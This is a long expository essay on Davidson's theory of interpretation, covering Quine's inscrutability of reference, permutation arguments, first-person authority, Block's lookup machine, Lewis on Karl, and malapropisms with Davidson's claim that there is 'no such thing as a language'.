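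This also weakens an objection from the English philosopher Michael Dummett. Davidson held that a word's meaning depends on its role throughout the language. Dummett argued that a child would then have to learn the whole language at once, whereas children learn it piece by piece. Davidson's theory describes the ability a speaker has and leaves open the order in which she acquired it. A child who uses a few words correctly may have a small part of that ability, just as the six rules cover a small part of French. But Dummett can fairly ask whether her few words mean the same as they will when she knows thousands, and Davidson's theory doesn't settle this precisely.

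Davidson does require speaker and hearer to share an understanding of the speaker's words. Anna has to expect Ben to take her words in a certain way, and he has to take them that way. They needn't speak the same language, and Davidson argues that they needn't have learned the shared way of interpreting her words in advance.

At the end of "First Person Authority" (1984), Davidson imagines two people who speak unrelated languages and are left alone together to learn to communicate. One speaks and the other tries to understand. The speaker need not use his native language, since the listener doesn't know it. The best he can do is apply a limited number of distinguishable sounds consistently to things he thinks the listener can see. If he succeeds, his words generally mean what he intends them to mean, although nobody else uses them that way.

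## Whether behaviour is enough evidence

Davidson's interpreter learns what Kurt means by watching and listening. In a 1994 passage that Gross (2012) quotes in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Davidson limits the interpreter's evidence to what an observer could plainly see without instruments, so she may not look inside Kurt's brain.

Some critics think this evidence is too thin, because several theories would fit everything an interpreter could observe and she couldn't tell which was true. Others think Davidson is wrong about what meaning is. On their view, what a person means depends partly on what goes on inside him, so a theory could fit all his behaviour and still be false. Better behavioural evidence might answer the first objection, but it wouldn't answer the second.

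### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any he knows. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a tentative translation. Once he has guessed which responses mean yes and no, he tests it by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. Suppose people always say yes when they can see a rabbit and no when they can't.

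Quine argues that a speaker's behaviour leaves open what the word "gavagai" applies to. It may apply to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. All three are present wherever there is a rabbit, so pointing at one does not distinguish between them.

The linguist could test whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part" by pointing first to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. The rabbit is the same but the part is different. To ask the question, though, he has to know which local expression means "is the same as". If that expression means "belongs to the same animal as", people will say yes even if "gavagai" applies to parts. He can keep either translation as long as he adjusts his translation of other words to suit it.

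Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. This thesis about what words refer to is usually called *inscrutability of reference*. It is one form of the *indeterminacy of interpretation*, the thesis that several different interpretations can fit all possible evidence, with no further fact that makes one of them right.

Quine moves from evidence to a conclusion about meaning by relying on a view of language that Lepore and Ludwig quote in *Davidson*. He holds that people teach and correct one another's speech by connecting sentences with stimulation they share, so "internal factors may vary ad libitum without prejudice to communication". A critic who believes that speakers have a concept of rabbits in their heads can accept everything Quine says about the linguist's tests and still reject the step from evidence to meaning.

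Davidson took over much of Quine's account, but he replaced the translation manual with a theory of truth. He also thought the evidence connects a speaker's sentences with the things the speaker is responding to, such as the rabbit, whereas Quine thought it connects them with patterns of stimulation on the speaker's senses.

### Moving every name one place

All of Quine's alternative translations of "gavagai" still relate to rabbits. Davidson accepted a more drastic argument, which uses a *permutation*, a one-for-one rearrangement of the things people talk about.

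Suppose the speakers of a small language talk about only three people. The language has the names "Anna", "Ben" and "Clara" and the verbs "sleeps" and "loves". Anna and Ben are asleep and Clara is awake. Anna loves Clara, and nobody else loves anybody.

Put the three in a fixed order: Anna, Ben, Clara, and then Anna again. On the shifted scheme, each name refers to the next person in the order. "Anna" refers to Ben, "Ben" to Clara, and "Clara" to Anna. If we left the verbs alone, "Clara sleeps" would come out true, since it would be about Anna, and the speakers reject that sentence. So the verbs have to shift as well:

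- "Sleeps" applies to a person if and only if the one before that person in the order is asleep. It therefore applies to Ben and Clara.
- "Loves" holds between two people if and only if the person before the first loves the person before the second. It therefore holds only between Ben and Anna.

| Sentence | Usual scheme | Shifted scheme | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna sleeps" | Anna is one of Anna and Ben | Ben is one of Ben and Clara | True |
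| "Ben sleeps" | Ben is one of Anna and Ben | Clara is one of Ben and Clara | True |
| "Clara sleeps" | Clara is not one of Anna and Ben | Anna is not one of Ben and Clara | False |
| "Anna loves Clara" | Anna loves Clara | "Loves" holds between Ben and Anna | True |
| "Clara loves Anna" | Clara doesn't love Anna | "Loves" doesn't hold between Anna and Ben | False |

The two changes cancel out, so the sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences with "not" and "and" keep theirs too, because these depend only on the truth values of the shorter sentences inside them. "Somebody sleeps" and "Everybody sleeps" also keep their truth values, since the shifted verb applies to exactly as many people as the usual one.

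The interpreter couldn't detect the shifted scheme by waiting for the facts to change. If Clara dozes off, the shifted verb "sleeps" applies to Anna as well, and "Clara sleeps" becomes true on both schemes. "Anna sleeps" is true on the shifted scheme if and only if the person before Ben is asleep, and that person is Anna. The sentence therefore has the same truth condition on both schemes, as well as the same truth value. Pointing doesn't help either. The interpreter may point at Anna and ask whether *that* person sleeps, but if "that" refers to the next person after the one she points at, the answers again fit both schemes.

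The same method works for any one-to-one rearrangement of any number of things. "London" could refer to Sydney as long as every predicate were reinterpreted to match.

### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Davidson embraced this result. Williams (2012), *Davidson on reference*, opens with his description of reference as a theoretical construct "whose function is exhausted in stating the truth-conditions for sentences". An interpreter observes people accepting whole sentences, not words referring to things, and she introduces reference to explain how a small vocabulary yields so many sentences. Any scheme of reference that gives the right truth conditions can serve this purpose.

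Davidson compared rival schemes to temperature scales to show that the result is harmless. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and both numbers are correct. The scales agree about which of two rooms is warmer and about whether two differences in temperature are equal. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and so are the steps from 50 to 68 and from 68 to 86 degrees Fahrenheit. Someone who reads a Celsius number as Fahrenheit will make mistakes, and so will an interpreter who combines the shifted names with the usual verbs. If she sticks to one scheme, she can use her own sentences to keep track of what a speaker means, as we use numbers to keep track of temperature.

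Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig objected in their 2005 book on Davidson that numbers can measure temperature on different scales only because they are richer than temperatures. Twenty is twice ten, but a room at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one at 10. But an interpreter may speak the same language as the person she interprets, and a language can't be richer than itself. Gross replies that they don't explain why the measuring system has to be richer. It may be enough that the system can be mapped onto another like it in more than one way. For example, one could use a ring of twelve identical beads to label another such ring in at least twelve equally good ways.

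### What inscrutable reference would cost

Many philosophers find the conclusion absurd anyway. Nimtz (2005) points out that, on this view, if you said "Gene Kelly was the greatest dancer ever", your assertion would be about Mount Everest and Khrushchev's shoe, among other things. Williams (2007), in *The price of inscrutability*, imagines someone who says "That red ball is shiny" while jabbing his fingers into the ball. Even then, the words "that red ball" would no more refer to the ball than to the Taj Mahal.

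Williams doesn't think disbelief settles the matter, since serious philosophers have defended other theories that most people can't believe. The defender can also make the theory easier to accept by keeping the truism that "London" refers to London, using "refers" in a thin sense that makes the truism trivially correct. He denies only that some single relation in the world ties the word to the city.

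Williams's own objection is that extreme inscrutability would undermine reasoning. Go back to the three people, and use the usual scheme before noon and the shifted one afterwards. Every sentence still has the right truth condition at every moment, so by Davidson's test the mixed scheme is as good as the other two. It follows that there is no fact about whether "Anna" has kept the same reference since the morning. Now suppose that someone reasons, around noon:

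1. Anna sleeps.
2. Anna loves Clara.
3. So somebody who sleeps loves Clara.

An argument that uses the name "Anna" in two premises is good only if the name refers to the same person in both. "The bank is muddy, the bank charges interest, so something muddy charges interest" fails if "bank" changes its reference between the premises. If reference were extremely inscrutable, one could place such a change between any two premises, so it would never be a settled fact that an argument was logically sound in this respect. Williams concludes that the case for extreme inscrutability must contain a mistake.

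Davidson can partly reply that the mixed scheme never takes anyone from true premises to a false conclusion, because each sentence keeps its truth condition. But the same is true of "This is water, so this is H₂O", and someone ignorant of chemistry would still be wrong to rely on it. Arguments like the one about Anna are better, since a person can see that they work without special knowledge of the things they mention. Williams argues that Davidson would have trouble explaining this difference. The objection doesn't automatically apply to Quine's rabbits, because whatever limits "gavagai" to rabbits and their parts may also rule out a word that keeps switching between them.

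There may also be a mistake earlier in the argument. Strictly, the shifted theory entails that "Anna sleeps" is true if and only if the person after Anna comes after someone who sleeps, not that it is true if and only if Anna sleeps. The two conditions are equivalent, but an interpreter could insist on the shorter one. Williams (2008) argues in *Permutations and foster problems* that if she accepts any equivalent condition, she revives the problem John Foster raised about theories that add irrelevant truths to a sentence's truth condition.

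Insisting on the shorter condition doesn't remove the difficulty. An interpreter who has noticed that people accept "Anna sleeps" when Anna sleeps could just as accurately report that they accept it when the person after Anna comes after a sleeper. Something has to make the first report the right one to build on. It is simpler only in a language that has a short word for sleeping and none for coming after a sleeper. Lewis could favour the first report by appealing to natural properties, as he also did against quus, but Davidson had no such theory.

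In *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, Jackman gives another reason to doubt that a shifted theory must be as good as the original. Davidson's truth theories are parts of larger theories of how people behave, so a change that leaves the truth theory just as good may make the larger theory worse.

How much this matters depends on what reference explains. Physicists used atoms to account for heat, then found that atoms also explained the jittering of tiny particles in water. Williams sees no obvious second use of this kind for reference. It helps to explain what sentences mean, and sentences explain the rest. He considers a possible exception, in which someone planning the seating for a meeting points at the chairs in turn and says "the boss", "a representative from the faculty board", "Ada". Everyone learns where Ada will sit although nobody has uttered a sentence, so the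 reference of her name alone seems to explain how they learn it. Linguists dispute whether "Ada" is here just short for "Ada sits here".

If Davidson is right, then, the difficulty is for theories of words and of logic, and Ben is hardly affected. He needs to know that "My arm hurts", said by Anna, is true if and only if Anna's arm hurts, and he can learn that from any acceptable scheme.

### "I know what I mean"

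The American philosopher John Searle thought that Quine's argument refuted its own starting point, the view that there is nothing more to meaning than behaviour. In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), he argues from his own case that he knows he means rabbits by "rabbit", rather than rabbit parts or rabbit stages, whatever an observer can tell. He has to understand the difference to follow Quine's puzzle. If the study of behaviour leaves this difference out, he concludes, then there is more to meaning than behaviour. More observations wouldn't answer this objection, because it is about what meaning is.

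Davidson had already tried to explain this sort of knowledge in "First Person Authority" (1984), reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). He agrees that people are presumed to be right about what they themselves believe, want or intend, but not about what others believe, want or intend. The presumption can't be explained by the fact that people normally need no evidence for such claims about themselves, because claims without evidence aren't in general more reliable than claims with it. Saying that people look inward doesn't explain it either, because we would still need to know why they see their own minds better than other people's.

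Davidson appeals to meaning to explain why a speaker can know which belief he has expressed when his listener does not. Suppose Davidson says "Wagner died happy", and he and his listener both know that he holds the sentence true and that he knows what he meant by it. He then knows which belief he has expressed, but his listener may not, because she may not know what he meant.

So Davidson has to explain why we should presume that speakers, but not their listeners, know what the speakers' words mean. A listener relies on clues, such as the speaker's other remarks, his education, his birthplace and what he is looking at, and she may be mistaken however easily she understands him. The speaker can't interpret his own words in this way. To say when his sentence "Wagner died happy" is true, he can't do better than to say that it is true if and only if Wagner died happy. His listener has no guarantee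 that this is the best way for her to put it. The friend who called a ketch a "yawl" could truly say that his word "yawl" applied to yawls, while his listener had to say that it applied to ketches.

Davidson thinks the asymmetry is clearest when two people with no common language are left alone to communicate. Nobody else speaks the makeshift "language" that one of them uses, so he cannot be said to misuse it. He may fail to be interpretable, but if he succeeds, it makes no sense to wonder whether he is wrong most of the time about what his own words mean. Davidson allows that a speaker may be mistaken about particular words, since their meaning depends partly on the clues he has given.

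This is an incomplete explanation of self-knowledge. Lepore and Ludwig object that an interpreter's need to assume something doesn't explain why it is true. They also point out, following the philosopher Bruce Vermazen, that people know many of their own thoughts without putting them into words, so an account that begins with utterances leaves much out.

Davidson can still reply to Searle. If Searle says "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits, not rabbit parts", an interpreter should accept that this is true and that Searle knows it. But every scheme that fits the rest of what he says will also make this sentence true. Gross adapts an example from Davidson to explain this. A speaker calls something "green" that the interpreter expected her to call "blue". The interpreter may suppose that she is mistaken about the thing's colour, or that her word "green" also covers the bluer shades next to green. She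 insists that by "green" she means green, and not green or bluish. She is right about that on either interpretation, so her authority about her own meaning doesn't help the interpreter choose between them.

Searle will say that what he knows is one definite thing, however others interpret his report. Davidson thinks this reply is tempting because we picture thinking as having an object before the mind that is exactly as it seems. If there were such an object, only one interpretation could be right, and the thinker would know which. Wittgenstein's example of the cube gives us a reason to distrust this view. A mental image of a rabbit is also an image of a rabbit's undetached parts, and Searle can't tell which he means by looking at the image.

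This doesn't defeat the objection, because Searle could know what he means without having such an object in mind. He could adopt Boghossian's view that the contents of thoughts are basic facts. But he would then have to explain what makes his thoughts about rabbits rather than rabbit parts, and his certainty that they are about rabbits doesn't explain this.

Lepore and Ludwig argue that radical interpretation depends on self-knowledge at an even earlier stage. To notice that Kurt accepts a sentence when it is raining, the interpreter must see the rain. They think she therefore has to know something about her own experience before she can interpret anyone. Gross answers that what she can work out from her evidence doesn't depend on how she got it.

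### Whether the evidence picks out a theory

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore make the complaint about thin evidence most directly in "Is Radical Interpretation Possible?" (1994). They argue that people's success in learning new languages doesn't show whether an interpreter could succeed with Davidson's evidence alone, because nobody who learns a language is in the interpreter's position. A child may be born with expectations about what languages are like, and a field linguist starts from theories that other languages have already supported.

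Davidson can answer that he was asking what evidence would be sufficient, and never claimed that people use only that evidence. This describes his project fairly, but it doesn't show that the evidence is sufficient. His only support for that is the outline of a procedure and the principle of charity that goes with it. If the procedure allows many theories, he has to say that the differences between them don't matter.

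Lepore and Ludwig think that for some differences he can't say this without contradiction. Suppose an interpreter could confirm both of the following:

- "Alpha is a gavagai" is true in the speaker's language if and only if Alpha is a rabbit.
- "Alpha is a gavagai" is true in the speaker's language if and only if Alpha is a squirrel.

Together, the theories imply that Alpha is a rabbit if and only if Alpha is a squirrel. If Alpha is either one, that is false, so at least one of the theories is wrong, even if we call them equally good.

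Ian Hacking had earlier raised this objection to Davidson, who answered that an utterance can belong to more than one language. The sentence is true in one language if Alpha is a rabbit and in another if Alpha is a squirrel, which is no more contradictory than a room's being at both 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Lepore and Ludwig reply that the speaker's language would then be identical with two different languages. Gross thinks Davidson can resist this by denying that any one language is *the* language of the speaker.

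The denial is consistent, but it weakens the comparison with temperature. Users of Celsius and Fahrenheit never disagree about which room is warmer, but two interpreters of the speaker who says "green" disagree about whether she has made a mistake about the colour. Davidson has to say that there may be no fact about this either. This is easier to accept for a borderline shade than for rabbits and squirrels. If a speaker chased squirrels, skinned them and kept them out of the rabbit hutch, an interpreter would have plenty of evidence about which animals she meant.

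Gross suggests that the excluded evidence from inside the head might sometimes decide between theories. Suppose someone who has had a shock gestures towards a bar and says "I need a drink". On one theory, English has two nouns spelled "drink", one for any liquid that people drink and one for alcohol. On the other, English has only the first, and the listener works out from the situation that the speaker wants alcohol. Scientists could look for patients who had lost one use of the word and kept the other. They could also measure whether the sentence produced a change in the brain's electrical activity that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and is associated with extra effort in fitting the word's meaning to its context.

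If such results could settle the question, the behaviour an observer can see unaided doesn't determine everything about a speaker's words. But Gross admits that ordinary tests for ambiguity might be enough in this case, and he doubts that brain measurements could settle the choice between the usual and the shifted scheme. Ben doesn't need such measurements at the bar, since he can fetch the right drink without knowing whether "drink" is one word or several.

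### The machine with every answer

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block describes a machine meant to show that behaviour isn't enough evidence, however much of it one observes. Programmers list every sensible typed conversation that would fit into an hour. A judge types a first remark, and the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with it and types the second line. When the judge answers, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

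Block's machine gives replies as sensible as a person's, but it only looks them up, and people wrote them all. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. By the same reasoning, the machine doesn't understand the judge. This objection is about what understanding is. The judge has all the evidence that conversation could give her, and she still reaches the wrong answer.

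Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge could type any of a thousand sensible remarks at each turn, there would be 10⁹⁰ possible conversations after thirty turns, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, because he is attacking the claim that the right behaviour is all there is to intelligence. His argument does not count against the weaker claim that such behaviour is excellent evidence of understanding.

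Davidson makes a stronger claim than that, but he doesn't have to accept that the machine is a speaker. In "Turing's Test" (1990), he argues that typed conversation doesn't give an interpreter enough evidence, because she can't see how the words are connected with anything else. Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when rain is falling on him, but the machine types "It's raining" because the sentence comes next on the list, whatever the weather.

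One can change the example to meet this reply. The machine could have a body, a camera and a microphone, and its list could pair every possible series of sights and sounds with a sensible movement or remark. It would then take an umbrella when it rained and laugh when Tomas's sprinkler fooled somebody. An interpreter without instruments would find nothing wrong, and the machine could go on like this for years, so that it had a history with the things it seemed to talk about.

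Davidson could answer that we do understand someone through the machine: its programmers. A recorded announcement means something because of the people who made it, not the loudspeaker. This seems right, but to give this answer he must know that the machine's remarks came from a list, and an observer limited to plainly visible behaviour doesn't know that. So the machine is a good reason to think that being a speaker depends on something about how one's behaviour comes about. But it excludes only one very strange way of producing speech, so it isn't a reason to think that speakers need matching inner representations, or that any particular inner item gives a word its meaning.

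### Lewis and the facts about Karl

Lewis published his own "Radical Interpretation" in 1974, as a reply to Davidson. He asks how we could work out what a man named Karl believes, desires and means from complete knowledge of Karl as a physical system, including what Karl does and everything that goes on in his brain.

Lewis uses several constraints to interpret Karl. Karl should have roughly the beliefs and desires that make sense for someone with his experiences, and these should make his actions reasonable. His words should have meanings that make him generally truthful. Lewis criticises Davidson for relying too heavily on language. He would rather work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, and then use them to work out what his words mean.

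The two projects also differ in aim. Lewis asks how the physical facts about Karl determine what Karl believes and means. He says he isn't really asking how anyone could find this out, since nobody will ever have all those facts. Davidson asks how facts determine belief and meaning too, but he thinks only facts an ordinary observer could discover can determine them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws the same contrast while discussing how researchers might work out the beliefs and goals of AI systems. He adds that Lewis's task is more realistic for AI systems, because researchers can know nearly everything about their computation.

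Counting inner facts as evidence helps with Block's machine, since anyone who knew how it worked would find the list, but it helps much less with reference. Whatever happens in Karl's brain when he sees a rabbit also happens when he sees a rabbit's undetached parts, so a complete description of his neurons would fit the usual and the shifted schemes equally well. This is why Lewis later turned to naturalness, which depends on how the world divides up rather than on what is in Karl's head.

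Lewis was confident that some such constraint would turn up. He wrote that if anyone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but seriously different interpretations of Karl, this would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. Davidson would conclude from the same proof that there was nothing more to find. Neither argues for his attitude at length, and it is hard to see what could decide between them.

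They disagree much less about how people understand one another. Even if Lewis is right that Karl's brain helps determine what he means, Karl's neighbours can learn what he means without examining his brain. Ben assumes that Anna isn't reciting from a list, much as he assumes that her arm is flesh and bone. He could be wrong about either, but as long as he is right, her words and actions give him the evidence he needs.

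## Slips, new names and invented words

Davidson's interpreter learned "Es regnet" by watching Kurt and his neighbours over many rainy days, but people also understand words they have never heard anyone use that way. In Sheridan's play *The Rivals* (1775), Mrs Malaprop boasts of her "nice derangement of epitaphs", and the audience realises that she means a nice arrangement of epithets. In "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986), which appears in *The Essential Davidson*, Davidson argues that a language learned in advance can't explain how speaker and hearer understand each other.

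Davidson's longest example comes from Mark Singer's 1977 article in *The New Yorker* about Goodman Ace, who wrote comedy for American radio. Imitating the way Ace talked, Singer writes that a listener shouldn't "take for granite" that Ace talks straight, and that anyone who argues with him is in for a "baffle of wits". Davidson also cites Archie Bunker, a character in a television comedy, who wanted a few laughs "to break up the monogamy". Ace used the wrong words on purpose. Bunker and Mrs Malaprop don't realise they are doing it, but their hearers understand them just as well.

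Davidson finds it easy to explain how a hearer understands a malapropism. The words would be absurd if taken in the usual way, and a word that sounds similar would make sense. It doesn't matter who has made a mistake, or whether anyone has. Davidson had believed that one couldn't use "malaprop" as an ordinary noun in place of "malapropism". A dictionary would have corrected him, but he had still understood Singer's "malaprop".

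The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that he doubted he had ever heard anyone do something like shouting "Water!" to warn of a fire, expecting hearers to take it as "Fire!". Davidson thinks such things happen all the time, if less dramatic cases count. New names are the most common example. In a small, isolated group everyone might know every name, but each new nickname, visitor or baby would change that. If Anna looks at the dog and says "Biscuit has eaten my lunch", Ben learns the dog's name and understands the sentence at the same time.

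### First meaning

Irony and metaphor depend on a difference between what a speaker means and what her words mean. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour means that the weather is awful, but the words don't mean that. Malapropisms seem to blur the difference, because what Mrs Malaprop has in mind takes the place of what her words usually mean. Davidson says that when she uses "epitaphs" for epithets, the word itself means epithets on that occasion. The alternative, which would restore the difference, is to say that the word still means inscriptions on tombs and that only she means epithets. Davidson uses the term *first meaning* for the literal meaning that words have on an occasion, as the speaker intends her hearer to take them.

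First meaning comes first in the order of the speaker's aims. Davidson imagines Diogenes asking Alexander the Great to stop standing between him and the sun. Diogenes wants Alexander to take his words as true if and only if Diogenes would have him move. He wants this in order to get Alexander to move, and he wants Alexander to move in order to leave a good anecdote to posterity. The first of these aims gives the first meaning of his words.

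Lepore and Ludwig give an example in *The Reality of Language* that shows why it is useful to have a notion of literal meaning separate from dictionary meaning. After hearing Mrs Malaprop use "derangement" to mean arrangement, someone remarks, "And that's a nice derangement of words." He also means arrangement, and he is being ironic, suggesting that the arrangement was not nice at all. Neither the literal meaning of his remark nor the ironic one is what a dictionary would give. A philosopher can reserve "literal" for dictionary meanings, but will then need another word for the meaning that the irony depends on.

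### Following one malapropism

Davidson tests three principles that he thinks many philosophers and linguists accept about first meanings:

- They are *systematic*. A competent hearer works out what a sentence means from its words and the way they fit together.
- They are *shared*. To communicate regularly, speaker and hearer must have the same method of interpreting the speaker's words.
- They are *prepared*. Speaker and hearer learned this method before the conversation, and it consists of conventions or regularities.

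Two people can share a method without speaking the same language. One might speak Mandarin and the other French. Davidson thinks malapropisms are compatible with meanings being systematic and shared, and cause trouble only for the claim that they are also prepared.

To show why, Davidson distinguishes a *prior theory* from a *passing theory*. The hearer's prior theory is how he is prepared in advance to interpret the speaker, and his passing theory is how he actually interprets her on that occasion. The speaker's prior theory is what she believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and her passing theory is the one she intends him to use. As before, a "theory" describes an ability, and nobody needs to have it in mind.

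Suppose that a visitor who has never met Mrs Malaprop hears her boast:

1. Before she speaks, he is prepared to take "epitaph" to mean an inscription on a tomb, and "derangement" to mean disorder.
2. She believes that he is prepared to take "epitaph" to mean a descriptive word or phrase, and "derangement" to mean arrangement. She is wrong about this, but it is also how she intends him to take them.
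3. He hears a sentence that, on his prior theory, praises a pleasant jumble of tomb inscriptions. She was talking about her own command of words, so this makes no sense.
4. He notices that "arrangement" and "epithets" sound like the words she used and would fit what she was saying.
5. He changes his interpretation of those two words, and keeps "nice", "of" and the grammar as they were. His passing theory now agrees with hers.

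The new interpretation has to fit into a whole system. If Mrs Malaprop adds that none of her epitaphs is ever rude, the visitor can infer that she never calls anyone a fool, because her word "epitaph" now has the whole role that "epithet" has for other speakers. Davidson's own sentence on this point has the two words the wrong way round, but his meaning is clear.

The visitor's passing theory may help him the next time he meets her, unless she has looked the words up by then. He couldn't have learned the theory in advance, because his evidence for it included the sentence he was interpreting.

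### Why Humpty Dumpty can't mean what he likes

If a speaker's intentions settle what her words mean, it may seem that anyone can mean anything by any word. Humpty Dumpty holds this view in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. He tells Alice, "There's glory for you!", and explains that by "glory" he meant a nice knock-down argument, because a word means just what he chooses it to mean.

In 1968 Alfred MacKay accused Keith Donnellan of holding Humpty Dumpty's theory that words mean whatever the speaker chooses. Donnellan answered that a person can't intend to achieve something by a certain means unless he believes the means could work. So a speaker can't intend his words to mean something unless he believes his audience could take them that way. Donnellan added that if he ended his reply with "There's glory for you", he might be guilty of arrogance, but his readers would understand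 him.

Davidson accepts this answer. Humpty Dumpty knows that Alice can't guess what he means by "glory", since he tells her that she doesn't know until he explains. So he can't intend her to take the word that way when he first says it. Once he has explained, he could use it again with that meaning.

| Speaker and word | What the speaker thinks the hearer is prepared for | What the speaker can intend the hearer to understand | How the hearer takes it |
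|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Malaprop, "epitaphs" | Epithets | Epithets | Epithets |
| Donnellan, "glory" | Glory | A knock-down argument | A knock-down argument |
| Humpty Dumpty, "glory", before he explains | Glory | Not a knock-down argument | Alice doesn't know what he means |

In §510 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks his readers whether they can say "It's cold here" and mean "It's warm here". On Davidson's account, the answer depends on who is listening. The words don't mean that when said to a stranger in a warm room, but two children who have agreed to talk in opposites all afternoon can easily use them that way.

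### What has to coincide

Davidson argues that speaker and hearer need not know the same things in advance, as the visitor's prior theory shows. When they understand each other, they share the passing theory, but they did not have that theory in common beforehand. So no language learned beforehand can explain their success.

One might reply that people share something more basic, such as a grammar and a skeleton list of words, and adjust the details as they talk. Davidson answers that a basic framework doesn't tell a hearer what a particular speaker means by particular words. People's frameworks may also differ. He cites the linguist Haber's finding that speakers of apparently the same dialect used different rules to form the plurals of words new to them, though he notes that others dispute the result.

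These answers show that a shared framework isn't enough for understanding, but they don't show that people could do without one. The visitor gave most of the words in Mrs Malaprop's sentence their usual meanings. If every word had been new to him, he would have had no usual meanings to adjust.

Davidson says that understanding is complete only if the two passing theories coincide. He admits that this brings back a form of matching. The match is in content. Mrs Malaprop and the visitor must interpret her words the same way on this occasion, so that they agree about what must be the case for her statement to be true. They need not have the same idiolect, since he will go on calling inscriptions on tombs "epitaphs". Nor do they need the same images or inner symbols, and Davidson expects them to reach the same interpretation by different routes.

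The visitor doesn't have to translate either. Lazurca, in *Overhearing uninterpreted sounds*, points out that Davidson's hearer must be *able* to say in his own way what the speaker said, but that understanding doesn't consist in doing so. But the visitor couldn't take "epitaph" to mean epithet if he had no concept of an epithet. Davidson sets aside how people acquire concepts and assumes that speakers and hearers already have plenty of them. Fodor could accept this whole account of Mrs Malaprop and add that the concepts are symbols in an inner code.

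### "No such thing as a language"

Davidson concludes the essay by saying that "there is no such thing as a language" if a language is anything like what many philosophers and linguists have supposed. People often leave out this qualification when they quote him.

According to Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, Davidson denies that anything meets three conditions at once: a finite set of rules describes it, people understand each other because they share it, and it consists of conventions they learned before the conversation. English meets some of these conditions, at least roughly, but Davidson denies that it meets all three.

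The qualification matters because Davidson had spent twenty years explaining how to construct a theory of truth for a language. Ian Hacking asked what would be left of this work if there were no languages for such theories to describe. Dorit Bar-On and Mark Risjord argued in 1992 that Davidson's conclusion would destroy it. Pietroski replies that the theories can describe what a speaker can do at a given time, which doesn't require languages in the sense Davidson rejects. The six rules for French would still describe someone who understood "Marie dort", even if nobody else spoke the same way.

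A critic in *Systematic Meaning and Linguistic Diversity* thinks Davidson should have gone further and concluded from slips and nicknames that meanings aren't systematic either, so theories of truth have no central place in an account of everyday language. This goes too far, because the visitor could draw conclusions from Mrs Malaprop's remark about rudeness only if her misused word worked in her sentences just as an ordinary word does.

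### Dummett and the common language

Michael Dummett replied to Davidson's essay in 1986 that nobody could deny the facts about malapropisms, but that he couldn't see how they led to Davidson's conclusion. The two returned to the subject in 1994 and argued mainly about whether a common language or an idiolect comes first in explaining what it is to speak. Davidson thought a language such as English is a convenient grouping of similar idiolects. Dummett thought that one can't explain what an idiolect is without relying on the idea of a shared language.

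Dummett also thought Davidson would have to regard people as deluded when they treat their language as the core of their cultural identity. Gumm (2013) defends Davidson in *Davidson and the Idiolectic View* but finds this position hard to hold "with a straight face". Davidson doesn't have to hold it, since he never denied that Welsh speakers talk alike and value doing so.

Another objection is that people correct one another's speech, which suggests that they have some obligation to a common standard. Davidson answers that nobody has a duty to speak as others do. People generally try to because it helps others understand them. The standard a speaker has to meet comes from her own aim of being understood. Dummett denied that he had ever believed in such a duty. He also conceded that Davidson was right, and "for the right reasons", that sharing a language as Davidson described it is neither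 necessary nor sufficient for communication. But he thought that a philosophical account of communication still needs the idea of a shared language.

Lepore and Ludwig think that the two men largely misunderstood each other, and that what remains of their disagreement depends on whether the question is about communication in principle or communication between human beings. Two gods who each knew everything about how the other was disposed to use words could talk without any settled usage, and could change all their words from one sentence to the next. Human beings can't do this, because we find out how a person is likely to use a word from how she has used it before or how people around her use it. Lepore and Ludwig conclude that for us a public language comes first, and we treat each person's peculiarities as departures from it.

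Critics compare Davidson's claim that conventions are inessential to communication with the claim that the senses are inessential to knowledge because an all-knowing being wouldn't need them. The second claim may be true, but an account of *human* knowledge that left out seeing and hearing would be a poor one. Davidson himself called knowledge of conventions a "crutch" that we can't in practice do without.

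This seems the right way to settle most of the dispute, but Davidson's case of two strangers needs some care, because they manage to communicate without starting from a common language or any shared conventions. Lepore and Ludwig answer that the strangers succeed by developing a settled way of using words as they go. If so, human beings need regular use, which two people can begin to build up between themselves, but they don't need to belong to an existing community.

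The word "convention" can also mean different things. David Lewis, whose account Davidson used, defined a convention as a regularity that people keep to because they expect others to keep to it, such as driving on the right. On this definition, someone who uses a word in a new way for the first time can't be following a convention. Lepore and Ludwig point out that people can adopt a convention before anyone has acted on it, as nations do when they agree on rules for treating prisoners of war. In this looser sense, Mrs Malaprop and the visitor have a convention for "epitaph" as soon as their passing theories agree. Armstrong (2016) similarly argues that people can extend or change their conventions in the middle of a conversation, and prefers this view to giving up on conventions as Davidson does.

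### From some words to all words

In *Temperate Semantic Conventionalism*, Abreu accepts about half of Davidson's case. Abreu agrees that conventions are never enough by themselves, because even when a speaker uses every word in the standard way, the hearer has to judge that she is doing so. Abreu also agrees that people can sometimes manage without a convention for a particular word, but denies that they could manage without conventions for language as a whole, just as the fact that any banknote might be a forgery doesn't imply that all of them might be.

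Davidson relies on radical interpretation for the general claim. If an interpreter could understand a speaker from scratch, she wouldn't need to share any conventions with him beforehand. Abreu thinks this argument fails too. It at least establishes less than it may seem to, since the interpreter could learn Kurt's words only because he used them in much the same way from one rainy day to the next.

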